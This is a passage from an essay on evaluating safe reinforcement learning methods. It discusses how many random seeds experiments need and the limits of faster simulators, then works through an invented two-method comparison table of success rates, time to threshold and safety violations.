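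The strongest reply is that runs can be made faster. The 10,000 trials in the 2020 study were manageable because programs in fast languages ran roughly 100 times as fast as similar ones in Python. On CRAX, the full set of experiments with ten seeds took two weeks on one GPU, compared with an estimated time of almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium. At CRAX's speed, 100 seeds would take about 20 weeks on one GPU or two weeks on ten, and 1,000 seeds would take almost four years on one.

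However, researchers tend to use faster simulators to take on harder tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* predicted this, and doubted that more computing power would solve the problem for future benchmarks. The long runs on CRAX are partly an example. Tomilin and colleagues trained ten seeds for 500 million steps each. With the same total number of steps, they could have trained 500 seeds for 10 million each, though the harder tasks may need the longer runs. Faster simulators also don't help with training on real robots, and they help little with language models, where running the model takes most of the computation.

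The recommended numbers of seeds, from five to 1,000, conflict less than they seem to. Five can be enough to compare two very different methods on one task, while hundreds may be needed to rank eight similar methods on 14 tasks. A researcher who can run only ten seeds can still do useful work by comparing fewer methods and claiming only large differences.

### One table for the invented example

*IOHanalyzer* (2020), which describes a tool for analysing optimisers, treats performance as a combination of three quantities: the number of evaluations, the quality of the solution, and the probability of reaching that quality. A researcher can fix any two of them and measure the third. Safe reinforcement learning adds harm as a fourth. A short table can cover all four, so readers don't have to accept the researcher's choice of what to fix:

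| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed within 1,000 episodes | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 15–95% | 48–100% |
| Mean time to threshold, failures entered at the cap | 550 episodes | 700 episodes |
| Median time to threshold, failures included | 300 episodes | 700 episodes |
| Average score after 500 episodes | not supplied by the example | not supplied by the example |
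| Average score after 1,000 episodes | not supplied by the example | not supplied by the example |
| Violations to threshold, successful runs only | 50 | 70 |
| Violations per run, stopping at the threshold or cap | 110 | 70 |
| Violations per run, if every run continues to the cap | 200 | 100 |
| Runs that succeed within 60 violations | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The missing scores matter because the rest of the table would be the same whether A's failed runs ended just below the threshold or collapsed to zero. A would be nearly reliable only in the first case. If its successful runs ended at 85 and its failed runs at 79, its average after 1,000 episodes would be 82.6. If the failed runs collapsed to zero, the average would be 51.

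A is the better choice for someone who trains in a simulator, where accidents are harmless, and needs a single agent that scores 80. This person can restart A's failed runs after 300 episodes and will need 450 episodes on average, compared with 700 for B. A is also better under a firm limit of 500 episodes per run, because B has no successes by then.

B suits a team that has one robot and one attempt of 1,000 episodes, because two of A's five runs would have left the team without a working agent. B is also the only choice for someone who needs a score of 90, and the safer one for anyone who plans to use the agent for a long time. The choice is harder for someone who can tolerate no more than 60 accidents in training, because A is more likely to produce a working agent within that limit, but that agent will have twice as many violations per episode in use as B's.
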